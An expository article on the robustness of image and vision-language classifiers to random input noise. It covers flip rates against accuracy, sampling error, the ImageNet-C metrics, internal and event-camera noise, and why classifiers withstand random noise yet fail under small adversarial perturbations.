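# Robustness of Classifiers to Random Input Noise and the Stability of Their Dynamics

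## What does it mean for a classifier to keep its decision under noise?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. Inputs after training often contain disturbances that the examples lacked, such as grain from a camera sensor or rounding errors. A classifier is robust to random noise to the degree that such disturbances do not change its decision.

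Researchers study whether a classifier keeps its decision under noise in two ways. Some add random noise to the inputs and count how often the answer changes, without examining the classifier's internal workings. Others treat the network as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes over time according to definite rules, and measure whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through. How far the two measurements agree depends on several notions that are easily confused.

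### Scores, decisions and boundaries

A classifier's input is a vector of d numbers. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, d = 784. The classifier computes one score for each class from this vector, and its decision is the class with the highest score. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) sets up the problem this way. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

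In an example with d = 2, an input has coordinates x₁ and x₂, class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂, and class B always scores 10. The boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. At the input (3, 4), class A scores 25 and class B scores 10, so the decision is A. The score margin, which is the lead of the winning class over its strongest rival, is 15. The distance to the boundary is 3, measured from the input to the nearest point on the line, (1.2, 1.6).

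Margin and distance measure different things. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin at (3, 4) to 150 but doesn't move the line, so the distance is still 3. In this linear example one can convert between them, because with the original scores the margin falls by 5 for every unit travelled straight towards the line. A neural network usually has a curved boundary and a margin that falls at different rates in different places, so a large margin does not guarantee a large distance. Definitions of the margin also vary. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts the score of the true class from the highest score among the other classes, so a positive value means an error.

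### Noise and its size

Random noise is a perturbation drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of the input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. Uniform noise makes every perturbation in some region equally likely.

Describing such a region requires a measure of size, called a norm. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Perturbations of Euclidean norm at most r fill a ball, and those of maximum norm at most r fill a cube. Uniform noise from the cube changes each coordinate independently by an amount between −r and r. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi,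 2018) uses the cube to model the error a device introduces when it rounds a signal to a limited number of levels.

The choice of norm matters more as the number of coordinates grows. Uniform noise that changes no pixel of a 784-pixel image by more than 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 1.6, sixteen times its maximum-norm limit. The norm can also change which point on a boundary is nearest. In the two-dimensional example, the shortest Euclidean route to the line lowers x₁ by 1.8 and x₂ by 2.4, so its maximum norm is 2.4. Lowering both coordinates by about 2.14 also reaches the line, by a route that is slightly longer in Euclidean distance but shorter in the maximum norm. Unless stated otherwise, distance means Euclidean distance.

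The length of a Gaussian perturbation in d dimensions is close to σ√d when d is large, because its squared length is a sum of d squares, each with average value σ². The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7σ, whatever the dimension. *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector* (Spokoiny, 2023) restates a bound from Laurent and Massart that limits the probability of lengths far from the typical value. For d = 784, the typical length is 28σ, and the bound implies that at least 98.6% of draws have lengths between 25.7σ and 30.3σ. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with d = 150,528, the typical length is 388σ and the corresponding range is 385.7σ to 390.2σ. The noise is almost fourteen times longer, but the range has nearly the same width. High-dimensional Gaussian noise therefore lies in a thin shell around the clean input, and very short draws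 practically never occur, even though the Gaussian density peaks at zero.

Reported noise sizes are easy to misread for the same reason. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi scale their basic Gaussian noise so that its squared length averages 1, then multiply it by a factor. A factor of 1 corresponds to σ = 1/√d, or about 0.036 for the 784-pixel image. Someone who read it as σ = 1 would overstate the noise 28-fold.

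Unlike all of these, an adversarial perturbation is selected by a person or a search algorithm to change a particular classifier's decision, subject to a limit on its size. If the limit is smaller than the distance to the boundary, no such perturbation exists. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, distinguishes adversarial tests, which check whether a harmful perturbation exists within the limit, from random tests, which estimate how probable one is when perturbations are drawn at random.

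An adversary who moves the input (3, 4) slightly more than 3 units straight towards the line always changes the decision. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 moves it across the line in about 0.13% of draws, and noise with σ = 3 does so in about 16%. The difference is much larger when the input dimension d is high, because random noise can then typically be longer than the distance to the boundary by a factor of order √d before it changes the decision, provided the boundary is flat enough.

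### Stable decisions and correct ones

A classifier can keep its decision under any amount of noise and still be wrong. The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It has no decision boundary, so noise cannot change its answer, but on a task with ten equally common classes it is right only one time in ten. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines one kind of robustness as the average perturbation needed to change a label, so it has to exclude constant classifiers.

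A test for noise must therefore specify what to compare the noisy answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature on adversarial perturbations, and all three carry over to random noise:

- Comparison with the classifier's own decision on the clean input reveals whether the decision changed. The share of noisy inputs on which it did is the flip rate.
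- Comparison with the true label of the clean input reveals whether the noisy answer is right. The share of right answers is the accuracy under noise.
- Comparison with the true label of the noisy input allows for the possibility that the noise has turned the input into a genuine member of another class.

Diochnos and colleagues have good reason to prefer the comparison with the noisy input's true label. A classifier that was always correct would still change its decision whenever noise carried an input across the true border between two classes, and a flip rate would count that change as a failure. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for the perturbed inputs are usually unavailable. Experimenters therefore tend to assume that the noise is too weak to change the true label. That is reasonable for light grain on a photograph of a dog, but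 less so for noise on an ambiguous handwritten digit. If the assumption holds and the classifier was right about the clean input, all three comparisons give the same result.

The share of predictions that noise changes, called the flip rate, can differ from the fall in accuracy. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) treats accuracy, accuracy under perturbation and the chance of an unchanged prediction as separate quantities. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean inputs correctly and is then tested on one noisy copy of each. The noise makes 100 of the correct predictions wrong. It also changes 20 of the 100 predictions that were already wrong, 5 of them to the correct label. The flip rate is therefore 12%, while accuracy falls by 9.5 percentage points, from 90% to 80.5%.

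Accuracy cannot fall by more than the flip rate, because every right answer lost is also a changed decision. But many decisions can change while accuracy stays level, if the noise mostly swaps one wrong label for another or corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

Some papers do not clearly distinguish keeping a decision from being correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods for robustness to random perturbations, defines its central measure with a formula that counts correct labels, then explains it as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) explains its measure in the same words. The formula and the explanation agree when the classifier already labels the input correctly. When it labels the input incorrectly, an unchanged prediction is still an error, so it counts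 as robust under the explanation but not under the formula.

### Layers as steps in time

A deep neural network computes its scores in stages, called layers. Each layer transforms a vector and passes the result to the next, starting with the input vector and ending with the class scores. If we call the vector at each stage the state of the network, an input traces a path through a series of states. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) treats this path as motion, with the layer number serving as time.

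This reading is especially natural for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the current state instead of replacing it. A computer solves a differential equation in the same way, adding a small correction at each short time step. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains how this observation leads to the neural ODE, a network whose state evolves continuously under a learned differential equation. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) describes the purpose of this motion as carrying inputs that are hard to classify to final states that a simple linear classifier can separate. In the two-dimensional neural ODEs of *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026), the early motion straightens a curved boundary until it is almost a line, and the later motion pushes the classes apart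 on either side of it.

The analogy has limits. A planet's law of motion stays the same from day to day, but each layer of a trained network generally has its own weights, as Storm and colleagues point out. The number of coordinates can also change from one layer to the next. And because a network has a fixed number of layers, theorems about long-run behavior do not apply directly.

To test whether a network keeps two nearly identical inputs close together, one can run a clean input and a slightly noisy copy through its layers and measure the gap between their states after each layer. If the gap grows by 10% at every layer, it is about 4.6 times its original size after 16 layers. If it shrinks by 10% at every layer, it ends up at less than a fifth of its original size. The result also depends on the direction of the noise, since the same layers can stretch a change in one direction and shrink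 a change of equal length in another.

A useful classifier has to keep some differences between inputs and often enlarge them, above all those between inputs on opposite sides of a boundary, so growth is not always harmful. A network whose layers shrank every difference to nothing would be as stable as possible, but like the constant classifier, it would give every input the same label. *Reversible Architectures* treats unstable forward propagation as oversensitivity to noise and attacks, but adds that stability is not sufficient for a network to perform well on new data.

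The central comparison is between how often decisions survive noise and how strongly the network's internal dynamics amplify a small disturbance. The first is expressed as a flip rate or as accuracy under noise. Researchers calculate the second from the network's derivatives (its Jacobian) and commonly express it as a growth rate per layer, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Neither quantity determines the other. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) observes that two classifiers can share a decision boundary and still deform nearby inputs in very different ways. In the earlier example with two coordinates, multiplying both scores by ten makes the effect of any disturbance on the scores ten times larger, but leaves the boundary and the flip rate at every noise level unchanged.

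## How is a noise test run, and what do its numbers show?

In a noise test, the tester runs a classifier on clean inputs and again on noisy copies, then compares the predictions. The result depends on how the tester makes the noisy copies. Two tests described as using Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 can differ severalfold in the amount of noise that reaches the classifier.

### Making the noisy copies

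A noise test begins with the choice of a noise distribution, which should resemble a disturbance the classifier will encounter in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, match several kinds of image noise to their causes. Gaussian noise can appear in low light. Shot noise arises because light comes in discrete units. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Speckle noise tends to disturb brighter pixels more.

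The noise level σ is meaningful only relative to the range of pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 is clearly visible as grain. On the other common scale, from 0 to 255, the same grain has σ = 25.5, and rounding the pixels to whole numbers would remove noise with σ = 0.1.

Most image classifiers also preprocess their inputs, typically by resizing the image, subtracting an average value and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 added before the division reaches the network with σ = 0.4, four times as strong as the same noise added afterwards. Resizing can weaken the noise, since averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the σ of independent noise. A camera's noise enters before any of these steps, so a test of camera noise should add it there too.

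Noise can push a pixel's value below 0 or above 1, outside the valid range. Many testers clip such values back to the nearest limit. On a black pixel, clipping removes all negative noise, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 brightens the pixel by 0.04 on average, and the noise's root-mean-square size drops to 0.07. The noise therefore depends on the image, and the black background of a handwritten digit receives weaker noise than the nominal σ. File formats can add further changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute their noisy images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a classifier tested on their Gaussian noise also faces slight compression errors.

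The tester then draws fresh noise for every input, preferably several times, and records each answer alongside the classifier's answer to the clean input. Repeating this at several noise levels gives curves of accuracy and flip rate against noise level.

Text needs a different kind of noise, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount. A tester can replace each character with a random one at a fixed rate, and this rate takes the place of σ. At a rate of 2%, a message of 200 characters contains about four errors. The assumption that noise leaves the true label unchanged is less reliable for text than for images, since a single wrong letter can turn "now" into "not" and reverse a sentence's meaning.

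### From changed answers to lost accuracy

Suppose again that a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean inputs correctly and that a tester makes one noisy copy of each. This time the results are:

| Clean answer | Noisy answer | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 840 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 20 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 60 |

The classifier is now right on 860 inputs, so its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 86%. It has changed its answer on 100 inputs, so the flip rate is 10%. The flip rate is larger than the 4-point drop in accuracy because some of the changes corrected wrong answers and others replaced one wrong label with another.

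Some published "flip rates" measure something other than this 10%. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, counts only changes from right to wrong. The example has 60 of these, which is 6% of all inputs or 6.7% of those that were right at first. Hendrycks and Dietterich's "Flip Probability" is the flip rate as defined here, the share of noisy images whose answer differs from the clean one. Their "Flip Rate" divides that share by the same share for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. If AlexNet changed 20% of its answers on the same images, the classifier in the example would have a "Flip Rate" of 50%.

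Accuracy is more useful for someone who wants to know how many mistakes noise will cause. The flip rate requires no labels, however, so an operator can measure it on the images that a camera collects in service.

### Sampling error

Flips may still be possible when a test finds none. If each draw has probability p of changing the answer, the chance of no change in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when n = 1,000 and p = 0.003. A tester who sees no flips in 1,000 draws can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the flip probability is below about 0.3%. For a camera system that classifies 30 frames a second with independent noise, a flip probability of 0.3% would mean a changed answer about every 11 seconds.

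The limit is roughly 3/n, so it shrinks slowly. Showing that flips occur less than once in a million draws takes about three million draws without a flip. Some certified radii (distances within which a decision provably stays the same) rely on similar confidence bounds.

How the draws are spread across photographs matters as much as how many there are. A thousand noisy copies of one photograph give a bound on the flip rate for that photograph only. A thousand photographs with one noisy copy each give a bound on the average flip rate for photographs of that kind, but don't show how the flips are distributed. A flip rate of 10% could mean that every photograph flips in a tenth of its draws, or that a tenth of the photographs flip every time. Ten draws per photograph would distinguish the two cases, because about 65% of photographs would flip at least once in the first case and only 10% in the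 second.

Repeated draws are also a poor replacement for more photographs. In the second case, a hundred photographs with ten draws each give no more information about the average than a hundred with one draw each. If none of them flipped, the 95% limit would be about 3%, ten times the limit calculated by treating all 1,000 draws as independent.

When some answers flip, using the same inputs in the clean and noisy runs makes the comparison more precise. In the worked example, only the 80 inputs that changed between right and wrong contribute to the change in accuracy. The standard error of the fall is √(60 + 20 − 40²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 4-point fall runs from about 2.3 to 5.7 points. If the tester had used a separate set of 1,000 inputs for each run, the margin would have been 2.8 points either way instead of 1.7.

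### ImageNet-C and the problem of a fair comparison

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned such tests into a shared benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three of the types are noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse. The others are blurs, weather effects and digital distortions such as compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow researchers to train classifiers on other distortions but discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, since that would make a classifier look more robust than it is.

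Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a classifier's errors on each one with AlexNet's. They add up the classifier's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. The result is the corruption error, and its average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has corruption errors of 80% for Gaussian noise, 82% for shot noise and 83% for impulse noise, which means it makes about four-fifths as many mistakes as the older AlexNet on noisy images. Its lead is much larger on clean images, where it makes little more than half as many mistakes, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

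A second measure, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error from its sum before dividing, so it compares how much accuracy the two networks lose. Suppose that, at one severity, noise raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 60% and a newer network's from 20% to 45%. The newer network's corruption error is 75%, because it makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, but its relative corruption error is 125%, because it lost 25 points of accuracy while AlexNet lost 20.

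ResNet-50 has the same pattern across the whole benchmark, with a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative mean corruption error of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that better accuracy explains most of the apparent gain. However, the relative measure penalizes accurate networks because they have more correct answers to lose. Later designs also improved on this measure, with ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet, reaching 80.1%.

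A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's answers stay the same under mild disturbances. Adding batch normalization, a method that rescales the values inside a network, to a network called VGG-19 lowered its mean corruption error from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its answers less stable on ImageNet-P. Both benchmarks average over more than noise, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of noise. It does show that a design change can help a network classify more corrupted images correctly and still make its answers less stable under small disturbances.

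### Results for current vision-language models

Many recent tests concern vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. On multiple-choice questions, they act as classifiers, with the answer options as classes. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 such open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered the images in 49 ways, including Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise at three severities each.

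On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image, nine of the models answered between 85.3% and 90.7% of the clean questions correctly. Strong shot noise lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by 12.9 points, to about 72%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models by 5.1 points. Upsampling, which alters the image's resolution, did far more damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points on average. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that noise leaves the positions of objects and edges intact, while resampling and blur disturb the small patches into which these models divide an image. They did not test this directly.

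A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret if the model could have guessed the answer from the question alone, so Saxena and colleagues also ran every model without images. Gemma's score fell by 44.1 points, to about 41%. The image therefore adds 44.1 points, and strong shot noise removes 29% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions that depend more on reasoning, the smallest Qwen model lost only 7.1 points without images, and its average score rose slightly when the images were altered. It appears robust on that test mostly because it made little use of the images.

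The benchmark's smaller differences could be due to chance. Its MMBench results come from 869 questions, with one noisy copy of each image per setting. If noise moved 5% of the answers between right and wrong, chance alone could shift the measured fall by about 1.5 points either way. The 12.9-point fall is much larger than that, but chance could move a result across the benchmark's 1-point boundary between "benign" falls and larger, "mild" ones. A different random seed, the number that determines each draw, would have produced different noisy images and perhaps different answers. Saxena and colleagues argue that they avoided sampling variance by fixing the seed, but that only makes the result repeatable.

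Losses were also moderate in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026). The strongest noise setting lowered the score of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, from 61.9 to 57.4 on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. The score of a version trained with a different method fell from 63.5 to 60.4.

Clean accuracy seems to be a weak guide to these losses. The review *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness in an earlier benchmark with 14 types of corruption. It also discusses CLIP, a widely used image encoder that turns pictures into vectors, and reports that as corruption becomes more severe, the vectors move closer together both between classes and within each class. Shrinking differences inside a network can therefore accompany worse decisions, which matters when inferring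 robustness from internal stability.

### Noise inside the network

All of these tests disturb the input. Noise can also arise within the network, especially when its neurons are physical devices such as lasers. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, simulated this case with small networks trained on handwritten digits. They left the images clean and added Gaussian noise to the hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output.

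Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the values it receives and passes it through an activation function, here the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose output lies between 0 and 1. Maksimov and colleagues describe the noise by an intensity D, which corresponds to a standard deviation of √(2D). They first added noise to the output of the sigmoid in a network with 20 hidden neurons and averaged the accuracy over 10 runs. Without noise, the network was about 94% accurate. Accuracy hardly changed up to D = 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.14, and then fell to 31.6% at D = 1, where the standard deviation of 1.41 is wider than the neuron's output range. Multiplicative noise, which grows with the neuron's output, reduced accuracy less, to 47.8%.

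Noise added before the sigmoid did much less harm at the same intensity. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it reduces the noise's standard deviation to at most a quarter of its original value. Its output also stays between 0 and 1 however large the noise is. A report therefore needs to include both the noise intensity and where the noise was added.

When noise was added after the sigmoid, it generally did more harm in the first hidden layer than in a later one. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the weights connecting each layer to the next. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of 20 independent noisy values with the same variance, the variance of the sum is that variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. In a network with three hidden layers, this factor averaged 13.3 between the first and second hidden layers, and they argue that noise accumulates when the factor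 is above 1.

That argument is incomplete, because the next sigmoid reduces each neuron's noise variance at least 16-fold, which more than offsets the 13.3-fold increase. The loss of accuracy must have some further cause. Neurons in the second layer may share noise from the same sources, so that their errors would no longer cancel when later layers combine them. The sigmoids also shrink the useful signal along with the noise.

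The same arithmetic gives the amount of internal noise that input noise produces. In the network with one hidden layer, the squared weights from the 784 pixels to a hidden neuron sum to 52.8 on average. Pixel noise with σ = 0.1 therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.73 to the input of a typical hidden neuron's sigmoid. Unlike the noise that Maksimov and colleagues injected, this noise is correlated between neurons, because all 20 receive the same noisy pixels.

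Noise in the weights requires another kind of test. An analog chip may store its weights slightly wrongly, and those errors stay the same for every image the chip processes. Testing 1,000 images on one chip therefore samples the weight noise only once. To learn how often chips of that design fail, a tester has to sample many sets of noisy weights.

### A sensor that produces its own noise

For some devices, such as event cameras, random noise is the main hazard rather than a stand-in for something else. Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when the brightness it detects changes by more than a threshold. Random fluctuations in the pixel's circuits can also cross the threshold and create false events. The rate of false events varies with scene brightness, temperature and sensor settings.

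Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak (2025), in *Learning from Noise*, added random false events to recordings from event cameras and measured the noise in false events per pixel per second, or hertz per pixel. The same noise level can add very different numbers of false events to recordings from different datasets. Recordings in N-Cars, a dataset with two classes, have 12,000 pixels and last a tenth of a second, so 1 hertz per pixel adds about 1,200 false events. In Mini N-ImageNet, which has a higher resolution, the same level adds about 15,400 in half the time.

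The table gives the accuracy of four kinds of network on N-Cars and on N-Caltech101, which has 101 classes, after ordinary training and without any noise filter. The four are a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a spiking network (whose neurons communicate in pulses) and a graph network (which treats events as connected points).

| Network | N-Caltech101 at 0.01 Hz | at 1 Hz | at 5 Hz | N-Cars at 0.01 Hz | at 1 Hz | at 5 Hz |
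|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 67.2% | 54.1% | 35.4% | 77.9% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| Vision transformer | 67.9% | 66.9% | 59.7% | 89.5% | 68.8% | 52.7% |
| Spiking | 58.4% | 45.1% | 31.6% | 89.2% | 82.3% | 48.9% |
| Graph | 55.3% | 43.7% | 16.0% | 78.0% | 69.7% | 46.9% |

At 5 hertz per pixel, every network's accuracy is close to chance on N-Cars, which has two classes. The ranking of the networks also depends on the dataset. The vision transformer's accuracy drops by only 8 points on N-Caltech101 but by 37 on N-Cars, where the spiking network does better at 1 hertz.

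The intermediate levels show why a single noise level is not enough. On N-Cars, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 56.5% when the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05 hertz per pixel, or from about 12 to 60 false events per recording. At 0.5 hertz, accuracy was back up to 69.4%, before it fell towards 50%. Someone who tested only at 0.05 and 0.5 hertz would have concluded that noise improves accuracy. The standard deviations Kowalczyk and colleagues publish measure the spread across noise levels, so they do not show how much of this rebound would recur with another draw of the noise or another training run.

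Filtering out false events helped only partly. A filter that deletes events without close neighbours raised the convolutional network's average accuracy on N-Cars across all 13 noise levels from 58.6% to 68.9%, but such filters also delete some real events. Training with varied noise raised the average to 91.7%.

Kowalczyk and colleagues also checked whether their artificial noise was similar enough to real noise. They pointed an event camera at a motionless scene under constant light, so that almost everything it recorded was noise, and added these recordings to N-Caltech101. For three of the four kinds of network, training with varied artificial noise still gave the best and most stable results overall. The exception was the graph network, which was more accurate at real noise levels near 1 hertz per pixel when trained only on artificial noise of that strength.

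## Why can a classifier withstand heavy random noise and fail on a tiny chosen change?

Image classifiers often keep their decisions under visible random noise, yet an adversary can usually change those decisions with a perturbation too small to notice. Much of the difference arises because, in a space with thousands of coordinates, only a tiny part of a random perturbation points towards any particular decision boundary, while an adversary can aim the whole perturbation at it.

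### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose an input lies at distance ρ from a flat boundary, and let w be the vector of length 1 that points from the input straight towards the boundary. A perturbation n changes the decision if it moves the input more than ρ in that direction. Movement parallel to the boundary has no effect, however large, so only the component of n along w, which is w₁n₁ + … + w_d n_d, matters.

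Under Gaussian noise with level σ, this component is normally distributed with variance σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²), which equals σ² because the squared coordinates of w add up to 1. The probability that the noise changes the decision is therefore Φ(−ρ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates, d. With ρ = 3 and σ = 1, it gives 0.13% for a million coordinates, just as it did for two in the earlier example. The typical length of the noise, σ√d, does grow with d. Photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, for which d = 3,072. If one lies 0.5 from the boundary and σ = 0.25, the noise changes the decision in Φ(−2), or about 2.3%, of draws, although it is typically 13.9 long, about 28 times the distance an adversary would have to cover.

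The effect of dimension is clearer if the length of the noise stays fixed. Noise of length 5, ten times the distance to the boundary, changes the decision in about 0.26% of draws when d = 784 and in about 1.5 of every 100 million draws when d = 3,072.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap between the two kinds of robustness is of order √d for linear classifiers, and gave an example that shows why. Each image contains one bright vertical or horizontal line. Images with a vertical line are also very slightly brighter overall, and those with a horizontal line very slightly darker. With 50 by 50 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.002 per pixel, the pixels of a vertical-line image add up to 55 and those of a horizontal-line image to 45. A linear classifier can therefore label every image correctly by checking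 whether the sum exceeds 50, without detecting the line.

An adversary can defeat this classifier by darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.002. The 2,500 changes all move the sum in the same direction, and their combined Euclidean length is only 0.1. Independent noise with σ = 0.05 changes a typical pixel about 25 times as much, but most of these changes cancel in the sum. The sum has a standard deviation of 2.5, so it falls below 50 in only 2.3% of draws.

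The √d gap doesn't explain why the distance to the boundary is so small. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard attribute it to classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. They show that a quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction in a 2-by-2 image, and that an adversary must then visibly alter the image to fool it. But deep networks are far more flexible than quadratic classifiers and are still vulnerable, so flexibility alone doesn't make a classifier robust.

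### From a random direction to a random subspace

Fawzi and colleagues (2016) extend the result to curved boundaries and to adversaries with limited freedom. They measure how far an input must move along a random line, in either direction, before the decision changes. Near a flat boundary, each unit moved in the direction that approaches the boundary brings the input about |g|/√d units closer to it, where g is a standard normal variable. If the shortest distance to the boundary is ρ, the distance along the line is therefore about ρ√d/|g|.

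The median distance to the boundary along a random line is about 1.5√d times ρ, but one line in twenty reaches the boundary within 0.51√d times ρ, and one in twenty reaches it only after more than 16√d times ρ. The general bounds are even wider. For a linear classifier with two classes, one setting of the theorem guarantees with at least 70% probability that the distance lies between 0.31√d and 33√d times ρ. The √d rule therefore describes the scale of the distance and can be far off for any single line.

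Fawzi and colleagues then consider semi-random noise, in which the adversary uses the best combination of m randomly chosen directions. A random subspace of m dimensions contains a share of about √(m/d) of the direction w, so the shortest distance to the decision boundary within it is about √(d/m) times ρ. This factor is 1 when m = d, where the adversary is unrestricted, and only 10 when m is 1% of d. The estimate becomes more precise as m grows. For m of 250 or more, the same setting puts the distance between roughly 0.9 and 1.14 times the estimate.

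To test the prediction, they measured both distances on 1,000 images for each of four networks and divided the average ratio by √(d/m), which would give 1 if the prediction were perfect.

| Network and images | m = d/4 | m = d/36 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

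LeNet is a small convolutional network, and the VGG networks are larger. The averages are close to the prediction, although the ratio varied from image to image, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 for the digits. These measurements don't cover purely random noise. Even the smallest subspace in the ImageNet tests had about 1,500 dimensions, which left the adversary many directions to choose from.

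Fawzi and colleagues also tested a non-random subspace, restricting perturbations to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized. They found a combination that made a network label the image a pineapple, although the altered image looked the same as the original. The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 input coordinates, so the √(d/m) rule would predict a perturbation about 15 times the minimum length, which can still be too faint to see.

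### How much curvature the argument can bear

Neural networks generally have curved boundaries, and a curve that looks negligible near the input can matter a great deal at the distance the noise moves the input. Suppose the classifier gives one answer everywhere inside a ball of radius 192, and the ball's surface is the boundary. The CIFAR-10 photograph from the first example lies inside the ball, 0.5 from the surface, so the radius is 384 times the photograph's distance from the boundary.

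Noise of length 13.9 moves the photograph almost entirely sideways. Over a sideways distance L, the surface of a ball with radius R bends inwards by about L²/(2R), which here is 192/384 = 0.5. This equals the photograph's distance to the boundary, so about half of all draws change the decision, compared with 2.3% for a flat boundary. If the photograph were just outside the ball, the surface would bend away from it by the same amount. The boundary would effectively be four standard deviations away, and about 0.003% of draws would change the decision. In all three cases, an adversary can reach the boundary with a change of length 0.5.

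The amount of bending grows with the square of the noise length, and the noise length grows with √d. The radius must therefore grow in proportion to d for the flat approximation to hold. The curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues has this form. At each point of a boundary between two classes, they fit the largest ball that touches the point and stays within one class, on whichever side allows less room. They take the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary and define the curvature κ as its inverse. Their result for nonlinear classifiers requires

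κρ ≤ 0.2m/(ζd),

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the radius must therefore be at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. When the condition holds, curvature widens the bounds only slightly, by factors of 0.875 at the lower end and 1.45 at the upper end.

For a single random direction, ζ is much larger. With d = 3,072 and the same setting, the condition requires a radius about 17 million times the distance. This is far stricter than necessary in the ball example, where a radius 3,840 times the distance would keep the bend to a tenth of the distance. The condition is sufficient for robustness to noise, but a classifier can violate it and still be robust.

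κ is hard to compute for a large network because it depends on the point where the entire boundary bends most sharply. Fawzi and colleagues instead drew two-dimensional slices through randomly chosen images, each containing the shortest path to the boundary and one random direction. In these slices, the boundary was almost straight except at corners where boundaries between different pairs of classes met. The curvature they estimated from the slices satisfied the condition for m around d/1,000, but the boundary may bend more sharply elsewhere.

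For random noise, though, such slices are still informative. Noise spreads over all directions, so the total bend depends on the average curvature, which a random slice estimates. A few sharply curved directions among thousands add little. In the CIFAR-10 example, a boundary that curved in only one direction would need a radius of curvature of about 0.06, an eighth of the distance from the photograph to the boundary, to bend by 0.5 under typical noise.

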